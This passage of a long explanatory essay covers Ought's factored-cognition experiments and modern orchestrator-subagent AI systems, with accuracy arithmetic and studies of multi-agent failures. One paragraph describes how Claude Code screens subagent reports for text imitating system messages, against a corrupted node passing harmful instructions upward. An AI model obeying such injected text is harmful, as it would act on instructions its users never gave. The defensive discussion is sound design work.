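To get from these judgments to a verdict, Ought used a weakest-link rule. Let sᵢ be the combined judgment for step i, and let t be a threshold. The method accepts a claim only if

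min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) > t.

Judges therefore need to catch only one bad step to reject a false claim, which suits a cautious overseer. But they accept a true claim only if they pass every step. Suppose they pass a sound step nine times out of ten, independently of the other steps. They would then accept a tree of four sound steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a tree of 20 sound steps about 12% of the time. Larger trees would need more reliable judgments at each step to keep accepting true claims.

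Ought also combined the judgments on a step into one number by taking a percentile. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The lower the percentile, the more influence the most doubtful judges have.

With the best settings for depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, of which ten were true. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, was therefore 10/11, or 0.91. There were 24 true claims in all, so its recall, the share of true claims that it accepts, was 10/24, or 0.42. But Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. Other settings give quite different results on the same judgments:

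| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

(The counts in the last three rows follow from the published rates. For the third row, Ought's own list has nine false claims accepted, not eight.)

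Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, and the last row barely improves on that. The depth-0 results show how much the fitting can inflate a method's scores. Those judges saw no evidence and performed at chance, yet the same search found settings that gave them a precision of 1.0, because the method then accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Depth 2's 11 acceptances are better evidence, but accepting one more false claim would have lowered its precision to 0.83.

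On average, judges did give higher credences to true claims than to false ones. When Ought scored each tree by the 25th-percentile credence for its weakest step, nine false claims and only one true claim scored below 25%. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, with average credences mostly above 50% even for false claims. Ought had hoped that bigger trees would do better, but depth 2 did not clearly beat depth 1.

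### The activists who were not in high school

One false claim in the data was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two genuine quotations from the review: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer was calling a group of adults in their twenties immature, which is clear from other passages, such as one where the reviewer mentions that one of them is a college graduate. A judge who sees only the two quotations has no reason to suspect that the claim is false.

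In Ought's description of the general pattern, the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The odds fall from 1.5 to 1 down to about 0.11 to 1, a factor of at least 13. Suppose four separate clues in the review each halve the odds. A judge who sees all four would put the probability at about 9%. A judge who sees only one, because the rebuttal has no room for more, would put it at 43%, well above the 23% threshold in the best-performing settings.

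The rebuttal was limited to 200 characters, while the relevant context might be scattered across a 5,000-character review. In some cases 300 characters would have been enough, but a higher limit would not have solved the problem when the evidence was spread thinly over the whole review.

Another weakness of rebuttals was that they could only quote the review. In a second example, an expert claimed that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made a political statement and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because a quote cannot show that something is missing from the review.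 Ought proposed letting rebuttals make their own claims.

Isolation also led judges to reject true claims. A review may praise a film by describing its scenes sympathetically for two paragraphs without ever calling it good. Someone who reads the whole passage can easily tell that the reviewer liked the film, but no short quotation from it would convince a judge.

### How much can these experiments support?

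Mosaic and Relay together took about 100 hours of work, according to Ought. This is less than 4% of the time the four-level tree in the previous section would need for one question. The factored cognition hypothesis is about trees at least that large, worked on by people who have practised, and nobody has run one. Ought called the 2018 sessions exploratory and expected them to improve its methods more than to test the hypothesis.

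None of the experiments rigorously compared isolated workers with people working alone. The solo times for Mosaic and Relay are estimates. In the claim-tree experiment, no judge saw an entire depth-2 argument at once, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from isolation and how much from the difficulty of judging a review through short quotations. The judges were also imperfectly isolated, because the pool of participants was small and many people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had been influenced and discarded the judgments of those who said yes. Ought's own staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and arguments.

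Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, with the same emphasis on brittleness. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did not seem very conclusive. He asked what had happened to the further experiments and what this implied for safety schemes that depend on factored cognition.

The experiments show only that capable people with very short jobs spent much of their effort passing information to one another, even on easy material, and that short extracts misled judges in ways the designers could identify afterwards but had not prevented. They don't show how much of either problem would remain after a few hundred hours of practice.

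### The dispute over what they showed

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, judged the idea much more harshly in 2022. He argued that humans are bad at splitting up intellectual problems, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows this. He called his post a rant and warned that it gave his intuitions, not his considered view. In his view, Ought's Relay experiment had simply confirmed the point. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn.

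This only partly matches the official account, though Wentworth thought it basically matched. Players on both Prize Strings and Empty Chairs built on each other's work. Mosaic would have supported his argument better than Relay. Its participants, who came from AI research organisations, spent about twelve times as long on questions that any of them could have answered alone in ten minutes.

His wider claim, which doesn't depend on Relay, is that a safety scheme based on factored cognition needs nearly every problem to divide well, including the sub-problems of the sub-problems, because one that doesn't can spoil the result. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. Another commenter, who had spent years on engineering teams, wrote that ten engineers can design something better than any one of them could, but only because they constantly explain things to each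 other and end up with overlapping knowledge of the whole project. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and a laser specialist who knows nothing about the algorithm won't think of it.

Wei Dai, who was not enthusiastic about HCH himself, replied that companies are a poor guide to it. He said economists attribute most of the inefficiency of firms to their members wanting different things, a problem that copies of one well-meaning person would not have. Wentworth answered that the startups he knew, with about 20 people who mostly did share a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems. A third participant agreed with him and described a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely, but they still needed a way to find out how much one person's risks affected the others. They spent hours every week negotiating rules until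 they put a price on each unit of infection risk.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more hopeful than Wentworth about trees of copies, but he had also predicted, before anyone played, that Relay would go badly. Shlegeris expected to need five hours to solve one puzzle, about cube numbers, alone. Shah guessed that ten-minute turns would slow the work more than fiftyfold, to over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, though he found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four and work out the answer. He would have been considerably more optimistic if each person had 30 minutes.

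Relay is weak evidence for either side, because Shah and Wentworth both expected something close to what happened. They differ over what would happen with longer turns and a well-rehearsed method. Shah pointed out that copies of a single model need to learn a working procedure only once, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth agreed that this was a real difference and said that testing it on humans should be a high priority. Ought's participants never developed a well-rehearsed method. At the end of 2018 they still had no norms that everyone followed, and in October 2019 Ought was still looking for a strategy good enough to teach.

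Ought later saw its experiments as closer to inconclusive than to failed. When its staff took questions online in August 2022, Ought said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the mechanism. After a failure, it was often unclear whether a simpler task would have tested the mechanism better or whether the mechanism just didn't work. Ought also said its findings had seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. This is a fair defence against Wentworth's stronger claims, but it leaves Ought without a positive result to counter them. If groups can't yet reliably judge claims about a one-page film review, there is little experimental support for the hypothesis that they can handle essentially all important tasks.

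### What Ought did next

Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments in late 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped forecasters build and track predictions. Elicit later became a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise papers. Ought still described Elicit in 2022 as an implementation of factored cognition, and defended the general approach in a post called *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Real users made it easier to choose tasks, because they brought questions they needed answered.

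One of Ought's examples is the question of whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received the treatment. The system could split this into separate questions about the participants and the researchers, then into whether there was a placebo, and then into which paragraphs discuss placebos. In the smallest task, a model checks whether a single paragraph mentions a placebo. Mosaic's participants did small, isolated tasks like this too, but they also had to invent a new way of splitting up every question, which they found hard. The question about blinding can be split in much the same way for every study.

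## How do today's orchestrator-worker systems isolate their subagents?

Unlike Elicit, a general-purpose system gets a different kind of request each time, so a language model has to decide how to divide each request when it arrives. The Research feature that Anthropic described in June 2025 is an example of such a system.

### One run of the Research system

Suppose a user asks which companies were building AI agents in 2025. The orchestrator, or lead agent, first reasons in writing about how hard the question is, which tools suit it, how many subagents it needs and what each should do. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so the lead agent's instructions allow one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for looking up a single fact. A complex question may get more than ten subagents. The lead agent then saves its plan outside its context window.

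Next, the lead agent writes a brief for each subagent and starts three to five of them at once. Each subagent has its own context window, which never includes the lead agent's reasoning or the other briefs. The subagent runs several searches in parallel, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again. Anthropic tells subagents to begin with short, broad queries because they otherwise tend to write long, specific ones that return very little. When a subagent has enough information, it sends its findings to the lead agent.

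In the 2025 version, the lead agent waits for the whole batch of subagents to finish. While it waits, it can't redirect a subagent that has misinterpreted its task, and the subagents can't communicate with each other. If one finds a directory that lists every company in the field, the others keep searching for those companies one by one. One slow search can also delay the entire run. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because waiting makes coordination simpler.

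The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can change its strategy and start more subagents, again with new context windows. When they do, the system passes the report and the documents to a citation agent, which looks for the exact places in the documents that support the report's claims. The user then receives the report with its citations.

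One subagent's findings can reach another only if the lead agent includes them in a later brief. For bulky results such as code or long reports, Anthropic recommends that the subagent save its work in an external store and return only a reference to it, which avoids losing detail through repeated retelling. Ought's pointers served the same purpose. The drawback is that the lead agent may pass on a document it has never read.

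### What a brief has to contain

At first the lead agent wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent took this to mean the 2021 chip crisis in the car industry, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. All three readings were reasonable. People sharing an office would soon have noticed the overlap, but isolated subagents can't, so the lead agent has to prevent it when writing the briefs.

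Anthropic settled on the four parts mentioned earlier: an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries. A better brief for the first subagent might read as follows:

- Objective: find out which car makers cut production in 2021 because they lacked chips, and by how many vehicles.
- Output: a table with the maker, the number of vehicles, the date and the source.
- Tools and sources: search company filings and the trade press, and avoid sites that only repackage other people's news.
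- Boundaries: leave out anything after 2021, because another subagent has the later years.

The objective specifies which shortage the subagent should study. A fixed format lets the lead agent compare several answers without reading the subagents' notes. Human testers found that early agents chose pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and specialists' blogs, and the guidance on sources addresses this problem. The subagent also has to search in the right place, since a web search won't find a fact that exists only in a company's internal messages.

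The boundary restores a little of the context that isolation removed, because it describes what another subagent is doing without including any of that work. To write it, however, the lead agent must already be able to identify where one subtask ends and the next begins. People in Ought's tree faced a similar difficulty, since they had to know what mattered to a problem they hadn't solved.

### The arithmetic of separate windows

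Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains why this trouble is worth taking. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more during a search, but it often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. For illustration, suppose that five subagents each read 60,000 tokens and return 1,500:

5 × 60,000 = 300,000 tokens read by the subagents

5 × 1,500 = 7,500 tokens read by the lead agent

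The lead agent reads one fortieth of the material. A 200,000-token context window is too small for one round of the raw documents but can hold 26 rounds of summaries if it contains nothing else.

Separate windows also help when the material would fit into one. Language models use the transformer architecture, which can relate every token to every other, so n tokens form n² pairs. Anthropic argues that models become less able to keep track of these pairs as n grows, and that this contributes to a gradual loss of accuracy. With the same illustrative figures, one window of 300,000 tokens has 90 billion pairs, while five windows of 60,000 have 18 billion in total, or 3.6 billion each.

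Each of the missing 72 billion pairs joins a token in one subagent's material to a token in another's. Most of these pairs are useless, but they include any that would connect Brook's shortage in February to Arden's late deliveries in March. After the split, the system can find such a connection only if the summaries include both facts.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for users of its coding agent Codex, gives much the same reasons. It distinguishes "context pollution", in which useful information gets buried under test logs and other clutter, from "context rot", in which performance declines as less relevant material fills the conversation. Subagents keep the clutter out of the main conversation, where the user has set out requirements and decisions. OpenAI warns that they use more tokens than a single agent would, because each one makes its own model and tool calls.

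### What a fresh subagent inherits

By March 2026, subagents were widely supported in coding agents, according to Willison (2026), who blogs about programming with language models. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* calls a subagent an "isolated" instance of Claude, but the detailed documentation qualifies that description.

A new Claude Code subagent doesn't see the main agent's conversation or the files it has read. According to Anthropic, the subagent's context window contains the task message that the main agent writes for it, standing instructions for its role, a snapshot of recent changes to the code, and the project's CLAUDE.md files, in which developers keep rules for the whole project. If the subagent can send messages, it may also get a list of other agents it can write to. Two subagents with quite different task messages can therefore share several pages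 of instructions. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip the CLAUDE.md files to save time and money, so a rule such as "ignore the vendor directory" won't reach them unless the main agent repeats it in the task message.

Besides answering questions, most subagents can search the web, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. A developer can take tools away, but Anthropic points out that a subagent without the editing tools can still change files if it can run commands. Another setting gives a subagent its own copy of the project so that its edits don't conflict with other changes. The fresh context window separates only what the subagent reads at the start, not the files it edits.

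Subagents can start subagents of their own, as nodes do in HCH, but the nesting is shallow. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation by default and 20 subagents at a time. Codex allows one layer and six open threads. OpenAI's *Subagents* advises users to keep the single layer unless they specifically need more, because with more layers a broad instruction can set off repeated delegation.

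Codex also has an experimental feature that looks more like Ought's work. A user supplies a table, and Codex starts one worker for each row with the same instruction, such as reviewing the program file named in that row. Every worker must report exactly one result, and the user can require the result to have fixed fields, such as a risk and a summary. A worker has 30 minutes by default, twice the time Ought suggested for a question.

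### Forks and teams

Both companies' products let a designer loosen these limits. A Claude Code fork gets its parent's tools and model as well as a copy of the conversation. Anthropic recommends a fork when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. If the conversation is 80,000 tokens long, three forks each begin with those 80,000 tokens. This takes less computation than it seems to, because the software can reuse the processing it has already done on the shared text.

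A fork isolates context in only one direction. The parent receives only the fork's final result, which saves room in the parent's context window, but the fork inherits everything in the parent's context. If the parent has formed a wrong theory about a bug, the fork starts with that theory in its context.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams, in which workers can contact each other. Each teammate has its own context window and starts without the lead agent's conversation, but it can message any other teammate by name. Teammates also share a task list. A teammate that finishes one task can claim the next without asking the lead agent, and the software briefly locks the list so that two teammates can't claim the same task. A teammate may do several tasks in one session, so it isn't stateless between tasks.

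Anthropic suggests using a team of agents for bugs whose cause is unclear, because a single agent tends to stop looking once it finds one plausible explanation. In a team, each member investigates a different theory and then tries to disprove the others'. The members need separate context windows to investigate independently, and they need to message each other to challenge the theories. Ordinary subagents could investigate separately too, but the lead agent would have to relay every objection between them.

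Teams are still experimental, and Anthropic leaves them off by default. It lists known problems with coordinating tasks, resuming sessions and shutting down teammates. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution, which is that agents cooperate efficiently when each treats the others as tools with a defined input and output, but do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An orchestrator with short-lived subagents follows the first, more efficient pattern.

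### Recursive language models

In all of these systems, the orchestrator reads the user's request and then writes out each subagent's brief in words. Neither step is practical if the request contains ten million tokens. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets the model divide such an input by writing a program.

The software stores the long input as a variable in a programming session, which runs each piece of code as the model writes it and keeps the results. The main model, called the root, gets only a short description of the input, which includes its length, how it begins and how to reach the rest. The root then writes code that cuts the text into slices, sends each slice to another model call with a question, and stores the answers in new variables. If the code prints something long, the root sees only the beginning. The run ends when the code puts an answer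 into a variable named Final.

In the example of the two packaging suppliers, the root would start with the input's length, about 1.2 million characters, and its opening text, which comes from a contract. It could write a loop that goes through Arden's 36 months of delivery logs, uses a model call to list each month's late deliveries, and adds them up. A second loop could make 35 calls, each pairing one month of Arden's log with Brook's emails from the month before. One of those calls would have Brook's February shortage and Arden's March delays in the same context window. The root would still have to come up with that comparison, but it wouldn't need to identify the important month first.

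An ordinary orchestrator could write 35 briefs, but it couldn't write one for each of the 36 × 36 = 1,296 possible pairs of months. A program can cover them all with one more loop. Zhang and colleagues regard making calls from a program as perhaps the most important part of the design, because the number of calls can grow with the length of the input or even with its square. The root's own window still limits it to at most K/c turns, where K is the size of the window in tokens and c is the number of tokens each turn adds. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and an illustrative 2,000 tokens a turn, the limit is 136 turns, but each turn can start any number of calls.

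Despite the name, most of the tests involve little recursion. By default, the calls go to a plain language model that can't run code or make further calls. Deeper versions give each call its own programming session. On a task with 20 queries whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries in a text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 58 with one layer of calls and 76 with three. The open model Qwen3-Coder did no better with the extra layers. It often wrote faulty code, and each layer gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other open models, found that deeper recursion produced redundant calls and long delays.

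*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design more formally. An ordinary language model extends a sequence by predicting from all of it, while a recursive model predicts only from the active frame, the part of the sequence that belongs to the current subproblem. When the model opens a subproblem, the parent's frame stays beneath the new one on a stack. When the model finishes the subproblem, it returns only the answer to the parent's frame.

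This is close to the definition of HCH. If M(P, R) is a model's answer to a prompt P when it can consult a machine R, then a recursive language model without a depth limit satisfies

R(P) = M(P, R),

which has the same form as HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH). In the default version of Zhang and colleagues' system, each call reads its slice, answers and keeps nothing, so it resembles an HCH node more than a Claude Code subagent does. The root can handle text without reading it, as people in Ought's meta-execution did with pointers. But the designers wanted to process longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues mention guardrails only as something that researchers have barely explored for these systems.

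### The designs side by side

The table compares the main designs on the six choices from the first section. The last two rows describe Claude Code's ordinary subagents (not forks) and its agent teams.

| Design | Memory between jobs | Sight of others' work | Knowledge of the overall goal | Brief and answer | Time or steps | What others can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | None of the current question, in principle | Answers to its own sub-questions | Only if the asker includes it | Short texts and pointers | Usually 90 seconds | Its questions and answer |
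| Relay | None of the current puzzle, in principle | All earlier notes and code | Full | The whole puzzle and a growing document | 10 minutes | Shared notes and code |
| HCH | None | Answers to its own sub-questions | Only if the asker includes it | One question, one answer | Depends on the version | Its questions and answer |
| Strong HCH | Within a conversation | Also copies that others refer it to | Can ask | An extended exchange | Depends on the version | Its messages; a shared memory in some accounts |
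| Orchestrator-worker system | None by default; notes or resumption possible | What the lead agent passes on, and shared files | The brief and the project's rules | A task message; a summary | Many tool calls, with an optional cap | Its report, files and sometimes messages |
| Agent team | Its window lasts for several tasks | Messages, task list and shared files | The brief, the project's rules and the task list | A first brief, then messages | Until it shuts down | Messages, task list and files |

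An HCH node can affect the rest of the tree only through its questions and its answer. A modern subagent usually has tools, may run for hundreds of steps and can write files that remain after it finishes, so Ought's argument about hidden state doesn't apply to it.

Anthropic says it gives subagents separate context windows to save room, and doesn't claim that the separation makes the system safer. It lists five benefits of subagents: they save context, limit tools, make configurations reusable, allow specialised instructions and reduce cost. Limiting tools is a form of control, but it would work equally well on an agent that had read everything. As a separate safeguard, Claude Code scans each subagent's final report for text that imitates system messages, and labels the report so that the main agent won't treat instructions in it as the user's. This addresses Christiano's worry that a corrupted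 node could copy harmful text into its answer.

A designer who isolates subagents to save context space has no reason to isolate them when space is plentiful or when they lack background they need. By default, Claude Code now lets the main agent decide to start a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. This makes sense if the aim is to get work done with less clutter, but Ought would have seen a worker who had read the whole conversation as a departure from its experiment.

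## When does isolation improve results, and when does it harm them?

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its Research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95. One task was to name all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent split the work among subagents and found the answer, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

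This example suits isolated workers unusually well, because knowing who sits on one company's board doesn't help a worker find out who sits on another's. It also takes a lot of searching, and Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to that. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A single agent allowed as many tokens as a multi-agent system, nearly four times its usual number, might also have done much better.

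### One agent with the same budget

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens, which cover the text a model writes while reasoning but not the prompt or final answer. Each question required several linked facts. In the design closest to an orchestrator with subagents, a planner divided the question into roughly independent parts, workers solved these in parallel on equal shares of the budget, and an aggregator combined the results. With 500 thinking tokens, averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent got 39.0% right and the parallel workers 34.2%. With 100 tokens, the workers led by 32.2% to 29.0%, but 100 tokens is too few for useful reasoning. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically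 tied with the best.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. This is a theorem about an ideal reader, though. If a model uses a long text badly, it is effectively working from a damaged copy of C, and the theorem doesn't say that the damaged copy beats a good set of summaries. Companies mostly build subagents for that case, which short factual questions don't test.

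Many studies that favour multi-agent systems compare them with a single model answering once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies and found that 53 of 123 gains over a single answer disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote. The multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget.

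This is weaker evidence against isolation than it may seem, because the agents in a vote are themselves isolated. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single run was right 67.0% of the time on average. A vote among five isolated runs was right 74.7% of the time, and a debate in which the five read each other's answers was right 71.5% of the time. The debate also used far more tokens. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 10 + 20r separate answers, where r is the share of each answer's tokens that the model writes itself. If r is one half, the debate uses as many tokens as 20 answers, four times as many as the vote.

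Debate can lower accuracy because agents also persuade each other of wrong answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer 20% of the time, and a right agent switches to a wrong one 10% of the time. Debate then helps only if fewer than 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, of the agents start out right. If 80% start out right, one round of debate lowers that to 76%.

### Long inputs

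The case for isolation is stronger when the input is long. Tran and Kiela cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 on how accuracy declines with long inputs, and predict that teams will catch up with single agents as the decline gets worse. Tests of recursive language models fit that prediction. GPT-5 did far better with slices of a long text than with the whole text, although the slicing program and the extra calls may account for some of the difference.

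Long outputs can be a problem too. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a small model answering a simple question made about one error in 1,000 short answers, but about one in ten once answers ran past roughly 700 tokens. Length may not be the cause, since hard questions may produce both long answers and mistakes. But Meyerson and colleagues observed that a confused model often repeated itself, adding more text to the context it was already failing to use.

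### Errors, votes and copies

Isolation also has a statistical advantage, even when context space is plentiful. If an agent gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the result, its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

EleutherAI, a research group, encountered this problem when it used GPT-3 to evaluate nested mathematical functions. With one level of nesting, splitting the problem into separate queries raised accuracy from 2.8% to 22.0%. With three levels, splitting raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.9%.

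A vote at each step changes the arithmetic. If five isolated agents attempt a step and the majority wins, the step succeeds when five, four or three of them are right:

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991

The chain of 100 steps then succeeds with probability 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 42%. With nine agents per step, it succeeds about 91% of the time but takes 900 calls instead of 100.

This calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but copies of one model that read the same brief make correlated errors. Suppose two of the 100 steps mislead the model, so that each copy is right only 40% of the time and the wrong copies all give the same answer. On those steps, a vote of five lowers the chance of being right from 40% to 32%. The chance of completing the chain falls from 42% to about 4%, although a single copy's average accuracy per step falls only from 90% to 89%.

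Copies behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project in 2026, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent in a swarm could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler able to compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

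Meyerson and colleagues addressed both the voting and the traps using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed completely with more.

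In the new system, called MAKER, each agent makes one move. Its brief contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns its own move and the new position, which goes into the next agent's brief. For every move, the software collects answers from separate runs until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the winner is right with probability

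1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.9 and k = 3, this is 99.86%, and the voting takes fewer than four votes on average. A chain of 100 such steps succeeds about 87% of the time. This method is more accurate than the fixed vote of five and uses fewer calls on average, because the system makes extra calls only where the agents disagree. A million steps need a wider margin or a better model. At p = 0.9, k = 8 gives about a 98% chance of completing all million steps without an error. If the model makes only one error in 1,000 answers, k = 2 gives about a 35% chance, and k = 3 about 99.9%.

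The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model without special training for long reasoning, and set k to 3. To reduce shared errors, the software discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that both are signs of faulty reasoning. This mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy suggests. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. When the software instead accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often. Even with the discarding, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system made every move correctly.

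Small steps were essential to keeping the cost down. Under the same simplified assumptions, if a model is 99% accurate per move and each agent makes 1,000 moves before a vote, the expected cost is about 23,000 times higher. Two agents will rarely produce the same 1,000 moves, so hardly any votes count toward a decision.

The puzzle is close to ideal for isolation. The position of 20 disks fits in a few lines and contains everything the next agent needs, and software can compare two moves exactly. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided what counts as a step, so, as they acknowledge, they tested whether models can carry out a known plan, not whether they can find one. Ought's participants also had to find the plan, which took much of their effort.

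### Conflicting decisions

Few real tasks have a state that fits in a few lines. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, raised this objection the day before Anthropic published its 90.2% figure. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to build a copy of the phone game Flappy Bird. It assigns one subagent a moving background with green pipes and another a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game or move like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine the two.

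Copying the user's request into both briefs would help, but Yan doesn't think it would be enough. Before splitting the work, the orchestrator may have had a long conversation with the user and looked through many files, and any detail could affect what a subtask means. He recommends sharing the full record of what earlier agents did. Even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may each be good but in different styles. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". Someone who draws a bird also decides how large the pixels are and how bright the colours should be, but nobody puts these choices in a brief because they don't think of them as decisions.

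He therefore advised most developers to use a single agent that works through the task in order, with a second model compressing its history if the task gets too long. He accepted subagents that only answer questions, which is how Claude Code used them at the time. A subagent that searches the code and reports where a function is defined makes few decisions that other agents have to match.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) narrowed his advice in *Multi-Agents*, saying that several agents now work well together as long as only one of them writes. The others can search, plan, advise or review. He still considers swarms of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction" and sees little adoption of systems in which several agents write in parallel.

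Yan's most interesting example favours isolation. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. The review worked best when the reviewer knew nothing of the writer's context. It had to infer the purpose of the code from the code itself, so it could question an instruction that the writer had obeyed, such as a user's request for something insecure. It also started with a short context, while the writer might have been filling its own for hours. Yan doesn't give figures for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

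Yan argues that, unlike a person, a model can review its own work without sharing the writer's blind spots, because agents act on what is in their context. He attributes any bias common to writer and reviewer to training, which he assumes is good. His point about context is compatible with Anthropic's 18 identical branch names, because those agents had nearly identical contexts and Cognition's writer and reviewer don't. But an error that comes from training would affect both writer and reviewer.

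The reviewer's lack of context is useful only because the writer knows what the user asked for and filters the reviewer's complaints accordingly. Without this filtering, Yan warns, the two agents can repeat the same exchange without making progress or start work that nobody wanted.

Cognition also lets a manager agent split large projects among other copies of Devin. At first, managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and wrote them as if the subagents could see everything the managers could. Subagents also failed to pass on discoveries that were important to the others' work. Cognition had to correct each problem separately and says the work isn't finished.

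### How teams fail

Yan argues from his company's experience, while Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied records of agents' actions in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts began with more than 200 tasks from seven multi-agent frameworks, and the collection later grew to 1,642 records. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. The team sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

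*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that misalignment between agents accounted for 36.94% of failures in an early version of the taxonomy. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown, in which the share is 32.3%. Much of this share comes from failures that a single agent can also have. The largest item, at 13.2% of all failures, is an agent whose actions contradict its own reasoning, and another 7.4% is an agent wandering off its task. The failures that could come from agents not knowing enough about one another are failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which add up to only 9.5%.

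These systems were also less isolated than an orchestrator's subagents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in Cemri and colleagues' sample shared a workspace, and proposes a separate list of failures for agents with private contexts. Some of the old failures get worse, including not asking for clarification and doing something other than the assigned task, and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job. The paper also argues that three of the old types don't arise when each agent has its own context: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps. But repeated steps still seem possible, since a subagent can repeat itself within its own job, and two subagents can unknowingly do the same searches.

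### Five designs on six sets of tasks

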